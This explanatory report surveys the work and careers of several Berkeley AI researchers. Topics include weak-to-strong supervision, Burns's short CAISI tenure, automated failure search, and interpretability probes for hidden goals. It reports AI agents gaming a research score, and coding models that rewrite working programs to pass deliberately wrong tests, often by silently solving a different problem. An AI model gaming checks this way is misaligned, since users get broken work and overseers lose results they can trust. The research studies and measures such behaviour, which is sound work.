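Others have since tried to explain why these methods work. *Beyond the Black Box* identifies the main theoretical question about weak-to-strong generalization, which is when a student will outperform its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a partial answer, which is that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and the student mustn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. For methods like ICM, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for labels that are simple to describe given what the model learned in its original training. This preference protects against fitting noise.

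In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had worked on the same problem at Anthropic. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, combines Burns's two projects. It trains a CCS probe on the strong model and gives more weight to examples where the probe agrees with the weak teacher. It also uses the teacher's labels to choose the probe's sign, which the original CCS loss left undetermined.

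The agents gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted. Their results were also less impressive outside the test. Their best method worked on mathematics and coding data too, but a different method gained only half a point when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and that gain could have been noise. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public tests of alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy.

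### The CAISI appointment

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. CAISI tests advanced AI models for the US government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI is unrelated to Hendrycks's CAIS.

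Anthropic, Burns's previous employer, was in a dispute with that administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

Accounts differ on how Burns lost the job. The Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign, and that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to Hansen. In *Third AI leader out in a year*, Straight Arrow News also attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic and reported that he held the post for four days. The Commerce Department says it chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

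The accounts differ on whether Burns ever properly became director, but they are otherwise compatible. Someone four days into a government job may still be in onboarding. The official gave no reason for the change of direction, and the Post's explanation would supply one. If that explanation is right, nobody at the White House noticed an employer listed on Burns's LinkedIn profile until after the department had picked him.

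Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, led CAISI for about three months. After he resigned in July, a Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, but in its April statement the department had simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, who heads the standards agency that houses CAISI, became acting director.

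On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the turnover. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Khanna described Burns as "ousted" after four days and asked for the specific justification by 1 September. He cited press reports for the ouster, so the letter doesn't independently confirm the Post's account.

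No later post for Burns is documented. In July 2026 his homepage listed four papers and no employer.

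## Where did the other seven go, and is their work AI safety?

Of the seven people other than Hendrycks and Burns, Erik Jones and Alexander Pan work most clearly on AI safety. Alexander Wei moved from safety research to making models better at reasoning. Ruiqi Zhong, Meena Jagadeesan and Frances Ding work mainly on other subjects, and Danny Halawi's papers are split evenly between safety and forecasting. The table is based on their publications rather than their employers, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic hire people both for safety work and for capabilities research, which aims to make AI models able to do more.

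| Person | Documented work | Post since Berkeley, with date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Jones | Safety | Anthropic (April 2025) |
| Alexander Pan | Safety | xAI (March 2026) |
| Danny Halawi | Half safety, half forecasting | No reliable source |
| Alexander Wei | Safety at Berkeley, capabilities since | OpenAI (July 2025) |
| Ruiqi Zhong | Another field: analysing large data sets | No reliable source |
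| Meena Jagadeesan | Another field: economics of machine learning | No reliable source |
| Frances Ding | Another field: machine learning for biology | Genentech (January 2026, second-hand) |

None of the seven has more than one documented post since Berkeley, so the first and the latest are the same.

### Searching for failures

People usually test a language model by writing prompts and reading the answers, which makes rare failures easy to miss. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) instead specified the kind of failure they wanted to find and used an algorithm called ARCA to search for a matching input and output. For example, they could search for a non-toxic input beginning with "Barack Obama" that led the model to produce a toxic output.

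This search is hard because very few pairs qualify, and an algorithm can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a number, to see whether it is getting closer. ARCA searches over the input and the output together. It found insulting statements about celebrities, French prompts that a model continued in English, and prompts that led a model to produce a particular name. One of the prompts was "Barack Obama is a legalized unborn", which hardly anyone would type. A search like this can prove that a failure exists, but not that users are likely to run into it.

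Jones then went to Anthropic, where SCAI listed him as a researcher on 26 April 2025. No later source confirms the post, but he has continued to work on the same subject. His papers on dblp include *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), whose co-authors include Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan, and *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

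### Reward hacking without training

Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt wrote *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). Reward hacking usually develops in training, when a model's weights change to favour whatever scored well. In-context reward hacking happens while people use the model, without any change to its weights. The model tries something, sees the result and tries again, and the growing record of attempts and results pushes it towards whatever improves the feedback.

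*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how models learn from rewards, credits the idea to Pan and his co-authors and describes it in loops where one model both writes and judges an answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also covers cases where the feedback comes from users' stated goals or the model's surroundings.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write a program, which they ran on some tests. They showed the model one test that the program failed, then had it revise the program, for up to eight rounds. They used a separate set of hidden tests to measure whether the program worked.

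The researchers then made two of the visible tests wrong by swapping their expected answers. Suppose the task is to double a number, and the expected answers are 4 for an input of 2 and 10 for an input of 5. After the swap, they are 10 for 2 and 4 for 5. A correct program fails both tests, and the model should leave it unchanged. The model can't edit the tests, so it can pass them only by making the program wrong.

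Chen and colleagues tried this on 184 problems with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six got worse as they revised. Most had their largest drop in the first revision and never recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse with further revisions, although it had kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to go back and forth, changing its program to fit a wrong test and then undoing the change when a correct one appeared.

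The models rarely used the crudest trick, adding a line such as "if the input is 2, return 10". More often they changed their interpretation of the problem and solved a different one. This made up 40–70% of the errors for most models, and it is harder to catch because the program looks like a genuine attempt.

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5 to count these errors before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. GPT-5's results had matched the researchers' own on 47 of 50 examples they checked by hand.

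| Model | Before training | After training | After training that included wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

The training raised the two base models' scores on a separate coding benchmark by 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points, but it also taught them to rely on feedback, which hurt them when the feedback was wrong. The trained Qwen model solved 47.0% of the altered problems at first and 41.4% after eight rounds. A version whose training included wrong tests improved from 47.7% to 50.5%, though it did slightly worse on the separate benchmark, apparently because it had become too resistant to correction.

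"Hacking" is a harsh word for some of this. Programmers often assume that a test is right when their code fails it, and a model may likewise rely too much on the tests. Either way, the user's working program is replaced by a broken one that passes more of the visible tests.

### Questioning a model's activations

Pan's later work tries to detect a goal or persona that a model's answers may not reveal. LatentQA, which Pan developed with Lijie Chen and Steinhardt, trains a second language model to answer questions about the first model's activations in ordinary English, whereas Burns's probe used activations to classify statements as true or false.

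*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how the training works. The researchers give the first model a prompt that sets up a persona or goal, and record its activations. Another language model writes a question about that persona and the correct answer. If the prompt tells an assistant to act like a pirate, for instance, the question might be about the assistant's tone. The second model then learns to produce the answer from the activations.

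Unlike Burns's method, LatentQA needs correct answers to learn from. The researchers have those answers in the pirate example because they wrote the prompt, but nobody has them for a goal that a model picked up by accident. LatentQA is therefore useful for safety only if what the second model learns carries over to cases unlike those it was trained on, which the survey lists as one of the method's technical challenges.

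Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), including four people from Anthropic, tested that in *Activation Oracles*. They combined Pan's training data with other tasks, such as predicting the words just before or after a passage, to make about a million examples. They then tried the model they had trained on 20 others that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their model named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique that looks inside a model. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, against 52%.

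These are good results for a method that wasn't trained on activations from models altered in this way. But a safety team couldn't rely on it, because it misses the secret word four times out of five.

Pan was working on safety at xAI by March 2026 while finishing his doctorate, according to his website. Hendrycks advises xAI, and he and Pan have written several papers together. One, from 2023, introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which measures how far AI agents give up ethical behaviour for reward.

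### Explaining data and predicting events

Zhong's main Berkeley result is a way to summarise a large collection of texts. Standard statistical methods can sort a million chat messages into groups, but they represent each group as a long list of numbers that someone has to interpret. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) built statistical models that use plain descriptions instead, such as "discusses the U.S. Election". A language model checks each description against each text and gives a 1 if it is true and a 0 if it is not.

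The method can then give each description a weight. In one of the team's examples, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. An English text about cooking scores −5, and a French text about football scores 3. The model makes a text's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, so the French football text is about 3,000 (*e*⁸) times as likely as the English cooking one. These weights would suit a collection of mostly non-English sports news.

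Finding good descriptions is harder than finding good weights, because a computer can improve a number in small steps but can't do the same with a phrase. Zhong and colleagues got round this in three stages:

1. They let a list of numbers stand in for each description and improved it in small steps.
2. They sorted sample texts by how well they matched the numbers, and asked a language model to describe what the best matches had in common.
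3. They removed the least useful description, found a replacement in the same way, and repeated the process.

They tested this on collections that people had already sorted by topic. On encyclopedia entries, the method's "sports" category matched the original "athlete" category almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1, but its "music" category matched "artist" much less well, scoring 0.37. They also used the method to find the kinds of question on which one language model beats another, which could help safety researchers. But it is a general tool that works just as well on news articles or photographs, so it belongs more to data analysis than to safety. There is no reliable record of where Zhong has worked since Berkeley.

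Halawi's best-known project is a forecasting system, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It answers questions such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by a certain date. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news about each, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. Language models then reason about the summaries and give probabilities, which the system averages after leaving out extreme values. To train one of these models, the team collected forecasts from an existing language model and used only those that had beaten the human crowd.

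They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

On 914 questions from after the models' training data ended, the system scored 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the combined forecast of people on prediction platforms and 0.208 for the best language model without the system. The system narrowly beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, on a selection of questions where the crowd was unsure and there was plenty of early news. But neither did well on those questions, since answering 50% every time would score 0.25. More usefully, averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

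AI forecasters have since caught up with human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, AFP reported that October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots ended in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

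Two of the four papers that dblp lists for Halawi are closer to safety. One, written with Wei and others, is about people who secretly retrain a model to do harm, and the other is about how models process false examples. The most recent of the four is ForecastBench (2025), a benchmark for AI forecasters. No reliable source gives Halawi's current position.

### Competing companies and similar networks

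Jagadeesan studies what happens when several companies offer AI models to the same people. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023), written with Michael I. Jordan, Steinhardt and Nika Haghtalab, shows that a lower Bayes risk can leave users as a whole worse off, even though each company can then make better predictions. Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any model could reach with the data available.

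A toy market shows how this can happen. Three companies each make a yes-or-no prediction about the same ten users, whom they can't tell apart. "Yes" is right for six of the users and "no" is right for four. Each user picks a company that gets them right, or picks at random if there is no difference. If all three companies predict "yes", they get 3.3 users each on average. One of them can get four users by switching to "no", and every user then has a company that gets them right.

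Now suppose better data make "yes" right for seven users. A company that switched to "no" would win only three users, so all three companies stay with "yes". Each company's best prediction is now more accurate, but the number of users who can get a correct one has fallen from ten to seven.

Regulators of AI companies might well care about this, but it is economics and doesn't depend on a model being dangerous. Jagadeesan's publications otherwise cover recommendation systems, advertising auctions and matching markets, and the main exception is the paper on in-context reward hacking. A version of Jagadeesan's website from about 2024 describes work done as a doctoral student, and no reliable source gives a later position.

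At Berkeley, Ding studied how to tell whether two neural networks represent information in a similar way. Researchers have many measures of this and need a way to choose among them. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding proposed comparing the measures with something observable. According to *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark of such measures, Ding and co-authors checked how closely similarity tracks differences in accuracy. If a measure rates two networks as almost identical but one makes far more mistakes, the measure has missed something important.

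The check is incomplete, because two networks can both be 90% accurate and fail on completely different examples. Other researchers have since addressed this by comparing the networks' individual predictions. The question matters for interpretability, so it has some bearing on safety, but Ding later changed fields to protein design.

Frances Ding's profile on The Org, a site that collects company staff lists, gives Ding's job as machine learning scientist at Genentech, a biotechnology company. The profile was online in January 2026, but at least part of it was out of date, because it described Ding as still working on a doctorate that ended in 2024.

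### From jailbreaks to the Mathematical Olympiad

Of the seven, Wei changed research direction the most. At Berkeley, Wei studied why jailbreaks still work on safety-trained models. By July 2025, Wei was a research scientist at OpenAI, leading an attempt with Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world math contest for high school students.

According to Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the students. It had two sessions of four and a half hours each, with no internet or other tools, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked each proof separately and then agreed on a score. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42.

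That was the minimum for a gold medal, and only 26 of the 630 students did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The model was not an official contestant. Google DeepMind's system got the same score that year.

Wei's team used a general reasoning model, not one built for mathematics. They relied on reinforcement learning and had the model reason for hours, whereas earlier models had taken minutes. No source later than 2025 confirms that Wei is still at OpenAI.

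### Can reasoning research count as safety?

One can reasonably argue that it can. Brown said the team had developed new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, and a proof that takes experts hours to mark fits that description. Burns's research on supervising superhuman AI deals with a version of the same problem, so better ways of grading long, complicated answers could also help with that research.

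The model also made no attempt at the sixth problem. Wei told Scientific American that one of the early signs of progress was a model knowing what it doesn't know, and he hoped future models would admit when they don't know the answer to everyday questions. An assistant that did this reliably would be safer to depend on. A third argument is that a researcher who understands how safety training fails may notice problems that colleagues would miss, but only from inside the company.

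However, the team described its purpose as capabilities research. Hsu said OpenAI's goal is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level understanding and reasoning, and that everything in the project had to be useful for that. The project would probably also break the CAIS rule against pursuing safety only by making AI more capable in general.

Stronger reasoning can also make safety problems worse. In the coding experiment, reinforcement learning greatly increased in-context reward hacking in two small models. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that giving a model more time to reason can strengthen the internal signs of reward hacking when its objective is vague. It also found that these signs often appear before the final answer, which might give a monitor time to step in. The study tested only a few models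 on a single benchmark.

The case against counting Wei's work as AI safety is stronger on present evidence. The grading techniques might help with supervision, but the team presented them as a way to build better models, and declining one Olympiad problem doesn't show that a model can reliably admit ignorance. The argument for working from the inside could be right, but there is no public record of Wei changing how OpenAI handles safety. DeepMind's equal score also suggests that AI would have reached this standard in 2025 without Wei, which limits both the credit and the blame Wei deserves.
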